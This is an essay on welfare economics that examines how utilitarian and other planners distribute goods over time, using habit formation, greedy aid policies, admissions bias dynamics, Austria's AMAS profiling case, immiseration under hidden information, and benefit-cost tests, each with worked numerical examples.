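The factor 1 − λ + αλ lies between 0 and 1, so the gap in reference points shrinks to a fixed fraction of its previous size each period. The gap approaches zero but never reaches it. The same is true of the gap in goods.

Suppose two households have reference points of 80 and 20. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the values Galanis and Veneziani use in their illustration, the factor is 0.9.

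| Period | Reference points | Goods received | c − αr for each household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 65 / 35 | 25 / 25 |
| 1 | 77 / 23 | 63.5 / 36.5 | 25 / 25 |
| 5 | 67.7 / 32.3 | 58.9 / 41.1 | 25 / 25 |
| 10 | 60.5 / 39.5 | 55.2 / 44.8 | 25 / 25 |
| 20 | 53.6 / 46.4 | 51.8 / 48.2 | 25 / 25 |

The gap takes between six and seven periods to halve. If a period is a year, this is quite fast, but if it is a generation, the richer family still gets about 23% more than the poorer one after ten generations. Over the whole future, the richer family receives 300 more units than the poorer one, which is as much as the whole society has in three periods.

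Convergence is slower when habits matter more. With α = 0.9, the split starts at 77/23 and is still 72/28 after ten periods. If α were 1, people would adapt completely, and the planner would keep the original 80/20 division for ever.

The economist Richard Layard anticipated this result in *Human satisfactions and public policy* (1980). According to Galanis and Veneziani, he proved in a single-period model that if expectations depend on past incomes, people who were rich in the past should get higher incomes than they would if everyone had the same expectations. He then conjectured that the distribution "should eventually become equal" if expectations adjust to experience and the planner does not discount the future. The condition about discounting is unnecessary. The planner never has to choose between better periods and worse ones, so the discount factor β does not appear in the argument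 above.

The assumption that people partly get used to their incomes has some support. Easterlin argues in *Income and Happiness* that people's material aspirations rise with their income over their lives and undercut the benefit of having more, although richer people remain happier than poorer ones at any given time. This fits an α between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show that habits work by subtraction, the assumption that makes the model so neat.

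### What remains unequal

The last column of the table conflicts with how the result was first presented. The 2020 working paper by Galanis and Veneziani states that inequalities of both consumption and welfare decrease over time, and that the optimum does not bring equality of "consumption, or utility, at any finite time". But their own condition for the optimum makes c − αr equal for everyone. Since everyone also has the same *u*, utility within each period is equal from the first period onwards, and only consumption and habits remain unequal.

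In the version published in 2022, Galanis and Veneziani dropped the references to welfare and utility and limited the claim to consumption, for which it is correct. In both versions they add that past inequality can still leave large inequalities over whole lives. This is true of goods, as the 300 extra units show. It is also true of welfare if we include the years before the planner took over, but from then on the two households have equal utility in every period.

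One can read the result as good news for utilitarianism. Bentham predicted that a prospering nation would make "continual progress towards equality" because wealth and poverty form different habits, and the planner's optimum does move steadily that way. The planner also starts with a large transfer, taking 15 units from the richer household if the two had been living on 80 and 20. This reading treats habits, like disabilities, as facts about people that the planner has to work with. People with different reference points then count as different for the purposes of distribution, and it is impressive that they end up with nearly equal shares.

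The less favourable reading is that the planner prolongs the inequality. History sets only the initial reference points. Later ones depend on what the planner hands out, so a child in the tenth generation gets 55 units instead of 45 because the planner gave that child's ancestors more. Galanis and Veneziani stress the case where λ = 1, in which a single period of equal shares would erase all differences in habits, but the planner still does not share equally. They suggest that people with the same function of consumption and habit are identical in the sense that matters, and that utilitarianism therefore fails to deliver equality even in the case most favourable to it.

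A numerical example shows the planner's reason. Let *u* be the square root, and suppose the planner gives each household 50 units in the first period. The household used to 80 is left with c − αr = 10 and the other with 40, so total utility is 9.49 instead of the maximum of 10. Later periods cannot make up the loss, because total utility in each of them is at most 10 however the planner divides the first period's goods. Equal habits have no value in the model, and the convergence is a side effect of dividing each period's goods as well as possible.

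The less favourable reading therefore depends on a reason to object to unequal goods when satisfaction is equal. Someone who wanted only to make satisfaction as equal as possible would choose the same divisions as this planner, so it seems wrong to blame adding up satisfaction in particular. If the 65/35 split is wrong, it is because satisfaction is a bad measure of how well off the two households are, as Sen had argued.

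### Measuring something other than satisfaction

Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. He called the living conditions a person achieves, such as being well nourished, "functionings", and the ability to achieve them "capabilities". Teschl and Comim (2005), in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, describe this approach partly as a response to the problem of adaptive preferences.

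Measuring functionings differs from counting goods. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom eats more but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. A measure based on functionings would give that person a claim to more food. It would also give a disabled person a claim to the equipment they need, even if, as in another of Sen's examples, they have a cheerful disposition and their heart leaps up at every rainbow. But it need not give any claim to a household that is merely used to luxury.

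Suppose the two households in the habit model do equally well with equal goods, leaving aside how they feel about those goods. Maximising welfare then requires a 50/50 split from the first period. This split loses about 5% of total satisfaction in the first period and under 2% two periods later, as the richer household gets used to its new income. That seems a small loss for avoiding generations of inequality. But it falls entirely on the richer household, and if that household's unhappiness is real, a measure that ignores it leaves out part of how its members' lives are going.

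Sen thought happiness was one valuable thing among several, and that pleasures and satisfied desires could count alongside facts such as whether someone is hungry, cold or oppressed. We might therefore count habit at half its actual strength, by replacing α = 0.5 with 0.25 in the planner's objective. The split then starts at 57.5/42.5 and reaches about 51.5/48.5 after ten periods. It is hard to justify one half rather than some other fraction.

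Galanis and Veneziani face the same problem with preferences shaped by past injustice. A planner could replace people's actual utility functions with idealised ones, but would have to decide what those should be, and would no longer be a classical utilitarian who takes people's satisfactions as they are. A planner could instead give more weight to the utility of people who had less in the past, but would have to find fair weights.

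Moving to functionings does not entirely remove the influence of custom either. Adam Smith, whom Sen cites as a forerunner, counted being able to appear in public without shame among people's needs, and noted that the clothes and shoes this requires vary between societies. That is a good reason to give a poor person more in a rich country than in a poor one. But a family that moves in wealthy circles could claim that it needs expensive clothes to avoid shame. To reject that claim, we have to say that looking respectable to fellow citizens matters in a way that keeping up with rich friends does not.

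## Giving help to whoever gains most from it now

In the habit model, the planner never had to choose between a better present and a better future, but real help often involves that choice. A training course or a cash grant can change how much someone benefits from the next one, so whom we help now affects how much good we can do later.

Agencies rarely work out the best plan for all future periods. A simpler method is a greedy policy, which gives help at each step to whoever gains most from it then. But if people who are doing well gain more from help, and people who are doing badly lose more without it, the same few people keep getting the help. Total welfare can then end up lower than if the agency had chosen recipients at random.

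### How an early advantage compounds

In *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) study a planner who can help *M* out of *N* people at each step. On average, someone with welfare U gains f(U) if they get help and loses g(U) if they don't. Help therefore makes a difference of f(U) + g(U), since it brings the gain and prevents the loss.

The important assumption is that f rises and g falls as welfare increases, or at least that f never falls and g never rises. This is a version of the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer and the poor to get poorer. For example, a job programme might do more for someone who already has a car and some savings, and an unexpected bill might do more damage to someone who has neither.

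Suppose ten people each start with welfare 50, and the planner helps one of them per step. Let f, the welfare a person gains with help, rise steadily from 10 at welfare 0 to 12 at welfare 100. Let g, the welfare a person loses without help, fall steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the same range. Both stay constant outside that range, and neither involves chance. At the first step everyone would benefit equally from help, so the planner picks someone arbitrarily, say A. A rises to 61 and the others fall to 49.25. Help would now make a difference of 11.92 to A and 11.74 to anyone else, so the planner helps A again, only because it helped A the first time.

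| Step | A (greedy) | Each of the other nine (greedy) | Total (greedy) | Total if the worst off get the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 287 | 34 | 596 | 589 |
| 40 | 527 | 17 | 679 | 690 |
| 100 | 1,247 | −42 | 866 | about 1,080 |

The greedy policy is ahead for roughly the first thirty steps, though never by much more than 1%, because A soon gains 12 from each round of help, while someone at welfare 50 gains only 11. Its disadvantage appears later, because each of the other nine loses more per step as their welfare falls. After about 58 steps, all nine are in the range where losses are largest. If the planner always helps the worst off instead, everyone has a welfare of about 108 after 100 steps.

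### When there is enough help for everyone

Wu and colleagues compare several policies, because planners differ in what they can measure. A well-informed greedy planner helps the people with the largest f + g. One who knows less might use f alone, or help whoever has the most welfare. Planners concerned with need can help whoever has the least welfare or whoever is about to lose the most. Wu and colleagues call the first three policies "utilitarian" and the last two "Rawlsian". The economists Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild had studied the two simplest policies in 1975, for managers dividing their effort among industrial projects. They called helping the most successful project "staying with a winner" and helping the least successful "putting out fires".

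Which policy wins depends on how much help there is. Suppose everyone's f has the same lower and upper limits, fₘᵢₙ and fₘₐₓ, and everyone's g has the limits gₘᵢₙ and gₘₐₓ. The *survival condition* is then:

M fₘᵢₙ > (N − M) gₘₐₓ

In other words, the gains of the people who get help exceed the losses of everyone else, even when the gains are as small as possible and the losses as large as possible. The example just satisfies this, since 10 is more than 9. Under this condition, helping the worst off eventually lifts everyone into the range where gains are largest and losses smallest. Wu and colleagues prove that average welfare then grows per step, in the long run, by:

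- (M fₘₐₓ − (N − M) gₘᵢₙ) / N if the worst off get the help;
- (M fₘₐₓ − (N − M) gₘₐₓ) / N under a greedy policy.

In the example, these are (12 − 4.5)/10 = 0.75 and (12 − 9)/10 = 0.30. Under the greedy policy, one person gains 12 a step and nine lose 1 each. In the long run, the person who gets help gains 12 a step under either policy, so the difference comes entirely from the losses of the people who don't get help.

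The proof allows for random ups and downs, so luck can move the help from one person to another for a while. Each time it moves, there is at least a fixed probability *p* that it will never move again. The probability that it moves again after *m* changes is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. Starting positions and luck decide who receives the help permanently.

A greedy planner who measures both f and g leaves the poor behind only if f + g rises with welfare. In the example, the sum rises from 11 to 12.5. If f rose from 10 to only 10.2, the sum would fall from 11 to 10.7, and the greedy planner would help the worst off. The shape of g matters too. In further simulations, Wu and colleagues find that the two kinds of policy do equally well when losses are the same at every level of welfare, and that greedy policies do better when the better off lose more and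 also gain more from help.

### When there is not

Now keep the same f and g, and still one person helped per step, but let there be thirty people. Even if all of them were in the best range, the one who got help would gain 12 and the other 29 would lose 14.5 between them. This is the *ruin condition*:

M fₘₐₓ < (N − M) gₘᵢₙ

The planner can't maintain everyone's welfare, and the ranking of the two policies reverses. Under the policy of helping the worst off, everyone's welfare falls together, and the average changes by (10 − 29)/30 = −0.63 per step. Under the greedy policy it changes by (12 − 29)/30 = −0.57. In both cases the 29 people without help lose 1 each, but the greedy policy keeps one person in the range where help adds 12, while helping the worst off always goes to someone who gains only 10.

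This resembles triage, in which doctors who cannot save everyone may save more lives by passing over the patients with the worst chances. But triage is easier to defend, because it can save several people who would otherwise die. In this example, one person gets richer for ever while the other 29 lose 1 a step, instead of the 0.63 they would lose if the help were shared among all 30.

With between 11 and 25 people, neither condition holds, and Wu and colleagues leave this case to future work. It may be difficult because the better choice could depend on how well off people are to begin with. For twenty people, the formulas give average growth of 0.125 from helping the worst off if everyone stays in the best range and −0.45 if everyone has fallen to the worst, compared with −0.35 for the greedy policy.

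### A simulation with American incomes

Wu and colleagues also ran their model with starting incomes from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US Census Bureau survey. They grouped 39,720 respondents into 206 simulated individuals, each standing for about 200 people, and counted $1,000 of income as one unit of welfare. One individual got help at each of 6,000 steps. The results are averages over 100 draws, although the appendix gives the number as 50.

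The greedy policies led at first, but the policies that help the worst off overtook them after "a few hundreds" of steps. Anyone who stopped the evaluation after the first hundred or so steps would have chosen the wrong policy for the long run.

Only the starting incomes in this simulation are real. Wu and colleagues generated f and g, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but is not evidence about American welfare programmes. The survival condition is also very hard to meet here. When one of the 206 individuals gets help, the smallest gain from help must be more than 205 times the largest loss without it. When ten get help, which Wu and colleagues also tried, it must still be almost 20 times as large, and few real programmes can be that effective.

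In another set of simulations, the limits of f and g differed between individuals. Helping the worst off still usually won by step 6,000 if the differences were moderate, and its advantage grew when being poor made people's losses much larger.

### College admissions

*Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) finds a similar conflict between what is best for the next decision and what is best in the long run. In its main example, a college admits 15% of applicants in each round and wants as many of them as possible to graduate. An advantaged group makes up 70% of applicants and a disadvantaged group 30%. Ability is measured from 0 to 1 and has the same distribution in both groups. An advantaged student's chance of graduating equals their ability, while a disadvantaged student's chance is their ability multiplied by a number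 *s*, which is 1 when there is no social bias and falls as bias increases.

Admissions affect *s* in the next round, and Segal and colleagues consider two ways this could happen:

- Under *representation* dynamics, *s* rises with the share of disadvantaged applicants who get in, because role models help later students succeed.
- Under *relative success* dynamics, *s* rises with how likely the admitted disadvantaged students are to graduate compared with the other admitted students, because a group whose members often fail acquires a stigma.

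In both cases outside influences keep *s* from falling below 0.7.

In the representation case, suppose *s* is 0.7. If the college cares only about the current round, it fills every place from the advantaged group, because the weakest student it admits has a 79% chance of graduating and the best disadvantaged applicant has only 70%. With no role models, *s* stays at 0.7, so the college makes the same decision and gets 134 graduates per 1,000 applicants in every round.

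Suppose the college instead admits 15% of each group for one round. It gets only 126 graduates in that round, but *s* then rises to 1. From then on, it gets 139 graduates per round by applying the same standard to everyone, so it recovers its loss within two rounds. With a discount factor above about 0.61, this is better than excluding the disadvantaged group for ever.

Segal and colleagues computed the best policy for a range of discount factors, under each dynamic and under an equal mix of the two. A higher discount factor meant fewer graduates and more fairness in the first round, but more of both over 150 rounds. They conclude that the real trade-off is between the short term and the long term. However, they measure fairness by the next value of *s*, which also determines how many disadvantaged students can graduate, so some of the long-run agreement between fairness and graduation is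 built into the model.

Reducing bias also doesn't always mean admitting more disadvantaged students. With a low discount factor of 0.2, the best policy admits none of them when bias is severe, under either dynamic. When bias is milder, the college starts to reduce it. Under representation dynamics it sets a lower bar for the disadvantaged group, but under relative success dynamics it sets a higher one, so that those admitted are especially likely to graduate. Segal and colleagues accept that some people would call this unfair whatever its later effects.

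Requiring equal treatment at every step may not solve the problem either. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) reports that enforcing equal opportunity at each decision harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, as earlier research had found. It also reports that simply maximising utility was just as harmful, although the earlier research had found it harmless. Planning ahead seems more promising. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) compares choosing whoever is most useful now with an "investment" policy that chooses people for how much they are expected to improve. Under certain assumptions, a simple investment policy has a price of fairness of zero, meaning that it achieves fairness without losing any utility.

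### Job seekers in Austria

From 2016 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a statistical system called AMAS to estimate people's chances of finding work. According to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the system's inputs included age group, gender, nationality group, education, health problems, caring duties, work history and how long someone had been registered with the service. It left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing. The system sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the AMS planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021.

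Most support was to go to the middle group. Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*. People with very low skills have almost no chance of a job, even after a little training, and people with very high skills will soon find work anyway. The same training makes a large difference to people in between, so spending money on them gets the most people into work.

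This greedy policy helps people with middling welfare first, instead of the best off. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues cover the case where the benefit of help rises with welfare up to a threshold and then falls. They find that people below the threshold can still get stuck in a "low-welfare trap", but their result is weaker here. Helping the worst off does at least as well in the long run with some positive probability, but no longer with certainty.

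AMAS might have created a trap of this kind. Because the score took account of how long people had been registered, someone who got little help and stayed unemployed could have got a worse score later, and then even less help. But the AMS was not a pure maximiser, because the law also required it to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment, and its advisers were to make the final decisions.

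Scher and colleagues simulated a simpler system inspired by AMAS, using made-up data. Their simulation had only two groups of job seekers, so they did not test the policy of favouring the middle. When the simulated agency used people's gender (or a similar trait) to predict their prospects, the skill gap between the privileged and underprivileged groups narrowed under every way of distributing help, but never closed. It narrowed least when only people with good prospects got help.

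The pattern reversed in one case, when employers were biased and the agency ignored gender. The gap then narrowed only if help went to people with good prospects. Scher and colleagues attribute this largely to skilled members of the privileged group finding jobs at once, which lowered the average skill of those still looking. The gap among the unemployed therefore narrowed partly because the privileged group was doing well.

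Austria's planned national launch of this profiling never happened, although Wu and colleagues write that the country introduced it in 2020. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020 for lack of a legal basis, and a federal court overturned the ban that December. In 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that judgment aside because the lower court had not examined how far the score would determine what happens to someone. A score that largely determines this can itself count as an automated decision.

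The federal court again ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025, because advisers could overrule the system. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the ruling supports the "continued use" of AMAS, but the system is not in use. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, and AMS head Johannes Kopf has said the project will not be revived. So nobody can now check whether the system would have left the low-prospect group further behind.

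### Short-sightedness and the sum

Wu and colleagues present their theorem as a comparison between utilitarian and Rawlsian policies. These labels are misleading because utilitarians want the most welfare over the whole future, and the greedy policy doesn't produce it when the survival condition holds.

No policy can do better in the long run than helping the worst off. At each step, each person helped gains at most fₘₐₓ, and each of the others loses at least gₘᵢₙ. Average growth in the example therefore cannot exceed (12 − 4.5)/10 = 0.75, the rate that helping the worst off achieves. A patient utilitarian would choose that policy, or one that does equally well.

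Wu and colleagues prove that choosing whom to help by lottery gives the same long-run growth, although it took longer to get there in their simulation. So the theorem is only a weak argument for giving priority to the worst off as such. To get the largest total, the planner has to lift everyone out of the range where losses are heavy, and a lottery eventually does that too.

An impatient planner can still favour the greedy policy. In the ten-person example, if the planner adds up everyone's welfare at every step with a discount factor of 0.9, the greedy policy gives a higher total than helping the worst off. With a discount factor of 0.95, it gives a lower total.

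Another problem is that the simulation treats income as welfare, so an extra $1,000 counts equally whoever receives it. Suppose the numbers in the ten-person example are goods, and welfare is their square root. Helping someone with 100 units then makes a difference of about 0.6 to their welfare at the next step, while helping someone with 10 units makes a difference of about 1.5. A planner who greedily maximised *welfare* would help the poorer person. Much of the harm in the example therefore comes from maximising money, which most utilitarians have never recommended.

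But patience and a proper measure of welfare don't always protect the people at the bottom. The theorem assumes that everyone's gains and losses have the same limits. Suppose only one of two people can get help at each step. A always gains 10 from it and B always gains 2, and whoever goes without loses 1. If the planner shares the help so that both do equally well, each gains about 1.36 a step. If A gets all of it, A gains 10 and B loses 1 at each step, an average gain of 4.5 per person. The greedy policy therefore produces the highest total welfare in the long run while making B worse off for ever, even if the numbers measure welfare perfectly and the planner doesn't discount the future.

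## Optimal long-run plans under which inequality keeps growing

In the last example, B fell behind for ever because help did five times as much for A. But inequality can also grow without limit among people who have equal capacities and start with equal shares, even when a planner looks ahead over all time and chooses the best plan available. Economists have found that this can happen when the planner cannot see who needs help most, or when some people care less about the future than others.

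### Needs that the planner cannot see

Atkeson and Lucas (1992), in *On Efficient Distribution With Private Information*, study an economy in which many people share goods and their needs vary unpredictably. A person's welfare in each period is θu(c), where c is what they consume and θ measures how much good it does them. A high θ might reflect an illness in the family. In the simplest case, everyone draws a new θ each period with the same odds, so nobody has a lasting advantage.

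If the planner could see θ, the best plan would give more to people with urgent needs and then start afresh in the next period. But only each person knows their own θ, so under that plan everyone would claim to be in urgent need. To deter false claims, the planner has to give less later to anyone who asks for more now.

Suppose that periods are generations, *u* is the natural logarithm, and the discount factor is 0.5. There is one unit of goods per family in each generation, and θ is either 1.5 or 0.5 at even odds. With full information, families with urgent needs would get 1.5 units and the others 0.5. When needs are hidden, the best plan for a family with an average share is roughly this:

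| What the family reports | Goods now | Share of goods in all later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | 1.40 | multiplied by 0.79 |
| No urgent need | 0.60 | multiplied by 1.21 |

A family without urgent needs would gain 0.5 × ln(1.40/0.60), or 0.42, by lying, but each later generation would lose ln(1.21/0.79), or 0.43, on average. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later generations have a combined weight of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so the total discounted loss is also 0.43, slightly more than the gain. A family with urgent needs gains three times as much from the extra goods (1.27), so it accepts the smaller future share.

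The planner makes these changes permanent because of diminishing marginal utility. Delivering a reward as a little extra for every later generation takes fewer goods than delivering it as a lot extra for one. A family's share therefore has no tendency to return to the average. The planner multiplies the share each generation inherits by a factor that depends on its report, so shares keep spreading apart.

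The first generation, taking into account its concern for its descendants, values the plan as much as an equal share for everyone plus 11% more goods in every generation. With full information, the equivalent gain would be 14%.

### Why the average stays at 1 and the typical share goes to zero

The multipliers, rounded to 1.2 and 0.8 for simplicity, average 1, so the average share stays at 1. But a family whose share rises once and falls once ends up with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original share. After 100 generations, the typical family has had 50 rises and 50 falls, and its share is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13.

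| Generations | Average share | Typical (median) share | Families above the average | Goods those families hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 38% | 63% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.36 | 24% | 77% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.13 | 14% | 82% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.017 | 7% | 91% |

Almost everyone's share tends to zero while an ever-smaller fraction of families becomes immensely rich, a process economists call *immiseration*. After 100 generations, the richest 1% of families hold about 38% of all goods.

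With log utility, the quantity of goods needed to raise a family's welfare by one unit is proportional to the family's share. Under the best plan, this quantity must on average be the same in the next generation as it is now. If it were lower, the planner could save goods by giving the family a little less welfare now and a little more later. So each family's expected share in the next generation equals its present share.

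MIT's *Lecture Note on Dynamic Insurance* (2012) derives the same kind of random walk for a broader class of utility functions, then applies the martingale convergence theorem. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. By the theorem, a martingale that cannot be negative settles at some value with probability 1. A family's share keeps being multiplied by something like 1.2 or 0.8, so it can't settle at any positive number and must settle at zero.

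Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, prove that immiseration also happens under the best insurance contract when a person's hidden circumstances tend to last, so that needs are not independent from one period to the next. Olszewski and Safronov (2020), in *Efficient dynamic allocations in endowment economies with linear utilities and private information*, find that there is always an efficient allocation with immiseration even if marginal utility does not diminish, so that each unit of goods adds the same welfare as the last.

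### Farmers and their lenders

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information*, had already found a similar result for hidden incomes. In their model, people with risky incomes get credit and insurance from a single lender who does not mind risk. Myerson (2025), in *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment*, gives a simplified version and suggests thinking of the borrowers as peasant farmers.

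In Myerson's numerical example, a farmer's harvest is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability. After a bad harvest, the farmer gets 0.965 from the lender and gives up future resources worth 0.672. After a good one, the farmer pays the lender 0.945 and gains future resources worth only 0.650. Good years therefore subsidise bad ones, and the loss of future resources is just large enough to stop a farmer with a good harvest from pretending to have had a bad one. The farmer's resources fall by an average of 0.011 per period and, with probability 1, decline without limit in the long run.

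In this model the lender only breaks even and the farmer gets the best possible terms, so the lender is not exploiting the farmer. Myerson finds the same drift into poverty when the lender can see the harvest but not how hard the farmer worked.

The result reverses if the farmer can deal with many competing lenders. The subsidy then becomes impossible, because a farmer with a good harvest could claim a bad one, collect the money and invest it with someone else. The farmer can only save in good years and borrow in bad ones. Resources then grow by an average of 0.025 per period and, with probability 1, grow without limit.

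Yet the farmer would choose the impoverishing contract in advance. It is as good for the farmer as a guaranteed income of 0.990 per period, compared with 0.975 when lenders compete and 0.760 without credit. Myerson concludes that farmers avoid impoverishment only if their right to use competing lenders is inalienable, since they would otherwise sign it away. He compares this to Solon's law in ancient Athens, which stopped citizens from offering themselves as collateral for loans.

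The example uses a discount factor of 0.9, so the periods after the first 50 make up only about 0.5% of the total weight. This is why the farmer prefers almost certain ruin for the sake of 0.015 a period. A farmer who cared more about the distant future would judge the two contracts differently.

### How much later generations count

Similarly, average welfare under the plan for families with hidden needs falls by about 0.02 in each generation, because the losses of families whose shares shrink outweigh the gains of families whose shares grow. The first few generations are better off on average than with equal shares, since the goods go to the people who need them most, but from the seventh generation on, people are worse off on average. The planner accepts this because a discount factor of 0.5 makes the seventh generation's welfare count for less than 2% of the first's.

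We can describe Atkeson and Lucas's planner either as caring only about the first generation, who care about their descendants, or as counting every generation directly but discounting their welfare at the same rate as the parents do. Both descriptions give the same sum, so counting later generations directly doesn't prevent immiseration. To prevent it, the planner has to give later generations more weight than their ancestors do.

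Phelan (2006) considers a society that does not discount the future. By this standard, growing inequality is "the worst one can do" if average welfare falls for ever. Phelan proves that such a society would limit inequality but still choose some, so people would be born with unequal prospects.

Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, show that the planner can prevent immiseration without giving up discounting. Parents in their model care about their children, and the planner also gives the children's welfare some direct weight, which makes the planner's discount factor higher than the parents'. Farhi and Werning prove that any such difference is enough for a stable distribution of consumption and welfare to exist, with nobody trapped in misery. This is true even if the direct weight on later generations shrinks towards zero.

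A penalty that falls on a family's descendants *t* generations from now deters the parents from lying in proportion to βᵗ, where β is the parents' discount factor. The planner counts the harm in proportion to β̂ᵗ, where β̂ is the planner's own discount factor. When the two factors are equal, a distant penalty deters as much per unit of harm as a near one, and the planner makes penalties permanent. When β̂ is larger, a distant penalty deters less per unit of harm. With β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.6, a penalty ten generations away deters only about a sixth as much per unit of harm as one that falls now. The planner therefore lets penalties fade, and lets rewards fade too, because the goods used for rewards would do more good elsewhere.

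With log utility, once the distribution has become stable and the average share is 1, the rule for a family's expected share is:

expected next share = 1 + (β/β̂)(present share − 1)

With the same two discount factors, a family with three times the average share can expect its children to have 2.67 times the average and its grandchildren 2.39 times. A family with a tenth of the average can expect its children to have a quarter of the average. If β̂ = β, the expected next share in the formula equals the present one, and this case leads to immiseration.

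Immiseration is therefore a fragile objection to maximising welfare over time, since a planner even slightly more patient than the parents avoids it. But that planner gives less insurance to the first generation, who would have preferred the original plan. The discussion of the present and the future below covers whether later generations should count for more than their ancestors want.

### Promises, floors and family size

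Immiseration also happens only if someone keeps the plan in force. Under the plan, people get less because of what their ancestors reported, and eventually most families would be better off with no insurance at all and would leave if they could. Myerson makes a similar point about the farmers, who in reality would rebel or flee before their resources fell without limit.

The planner would also be tempted to abandon the plan. After 100 generations, the families differ only in the shares they have inherited. A planner who chose a new plan then, with the same objective, would give them equal shares and start again. The original plan is best only when judged from the date the planner chose it.

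A floor under welfare can also stop inequality from growing forever. In *Efficiency and Equality in a Simple Model of Unemployment Insurance*, Atkeson and Lucas (1993) study insurance for workers who may lose their jobs, and assume that nobody's expected future welfare may fall below a set level. Under the best insurance scheme, the distribution of claims to future welfare then becomes stable. A worker near the floor has little more to lose, so the planner can no longer rely on ever larger cuts to keep the worker's reports honest. If the floor binds, it makes the first generation worse off by ruling out some insurance that they would have chosen.

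Hosseini, Jones and Shourideh reach a stable distribution without imposing such a floor, in a model where parents differ in productivity and the planner also chooses family size. Whenever a family line has the highest possible productivity, the best contract resets each child's expected welfare to a high level that doesn't depend on the family's history, so no family line is stuck in misery. Some inequality remains even when productivity is public, because the utilitarian planner in this model allows unequal consumption.

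### People who differ in patience

The other route to growing inequality does not require private information. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, suggested that if some families discount the future more than others, society would eventually divide into thrifty people with all they could want and improvident people living at subsistence.

Suppose that A and B share 100 units of goods in every period. Both have log utility, but A's discount factor is 0.96 and B's is 0.94. A planner who gives them equal weight and uses their own discount factors maximises 0.96ᵗ ln(c_A) + 0.94ᵗ ln(c_B) in each period *t*. As before, the last unit must add the same amount to this sum whoever gets it, so 0.96ᵗ/c_A must equal 0.94ᵗ/c_B. A's and B's shares are therefore proportional to 0.96ᵗ and 0.94ᵗ.

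| Period | A / B with equal weights | A / B with equal starting wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |
| 50 | 74 / 26 | 66 / 34 |
| 100 | 89 / 11 | 85 / 15 |

With equal weights, B gets less than A in every period after the first and is never compensated, because a lower discount factor also reduces B's total weight in the sum. The last column shows what would happen if A and B started with equal wealth and could borrow from each other freely. B would then have more than A for about the first 19 periods and less after that, and B's share would still tend to zero.

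Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied Ramsey's conjecture in a market economy where people save by owning capital and cannot borrow against their future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on what they earn. The ban on borrowing keeps their share from going to zero the way B's does. Becker's result describes only the steady state, which some equilibria of this kind of model never reach.

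The conclusion also depends on using each person's own discount factor. A planner who applied a single discount factor to both A and B would divide the goods equally in every period, since their utility functions are otherwise the same. But both would want to undo that division. B would offer A some of next year's goods in return for a smaller amount now, and A would accept. It is hard to see why a planner should stop them if they are individuals, but if they are families, the people who will have to live on 11 units have no say in the trade.

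## Welfare measured in money or weighted to fit existing incomes

The planners in the earlier models knew how much welfare each person would get from a given amount of goods. Real governments don't, so when they assess a road or a safety rule they usually measure its benefits in money. Money is much easier to measure than welfare, but this method gives richer people more influence over the result.

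### Adding up dollars

A person's *willingness to pay* for something is the most they would pay to get it. A project passes a benefit-cost analysis if the total willingness to pay of everyone it would help is greater than its costs.

How much people will pay for something depends on their income as well as on how much they would benefit. Suppose a flood defence could protect either a rich district, where each household has an income of 100,000, or a poor district with the same number of households, where each has 10,000. In either district, it would raise each household's welfare by 0.01. If welfare is the natural logarithm of income, each rich household would pay about 1,000 for the defence and each poor household about 100. Measured in money, the defence is therefore worth ten times as much in the rich district, although it would increase welfare equally in either.

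Economists were once more reluctant to add up money. Pigou's case for moving income from rich to poor relied on comparing their satisfaction. In 1932, Lionel Robbins objected that nobody can make such comparisons, because nobody can observe other people's satisfaction (Stanton 2010, *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*). Many economists then relied instead on the Pareto principle, by which an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. But almost every real policy makes somebody worse off, so this principle alone can recommend very little.

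Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way round the problem at the end of the 1930s. A policy passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The winners need not actually pay the compensation.

Suppose a project gives 300 to someone with an income of 100,000 and takes 200 from someone with an income of 10,000. Welfare is again the logarithm of income.

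| | Richer person | Poorer person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in money | +300 | −200 | +100 |
| Change in welfare, no compensation | +0.0030 | −0.0202 | −0.0172 |
| Change in welfare if the winner pays the loser 200 | +0.0010 | 0 | +0.0010 |

The project passes the test because the winner could pay 200 and keep 100. If the winner does pay, almost anyone would call the project an improvement. If not, the poorer person loses nearly seven times as much welfare as the richer person gains.

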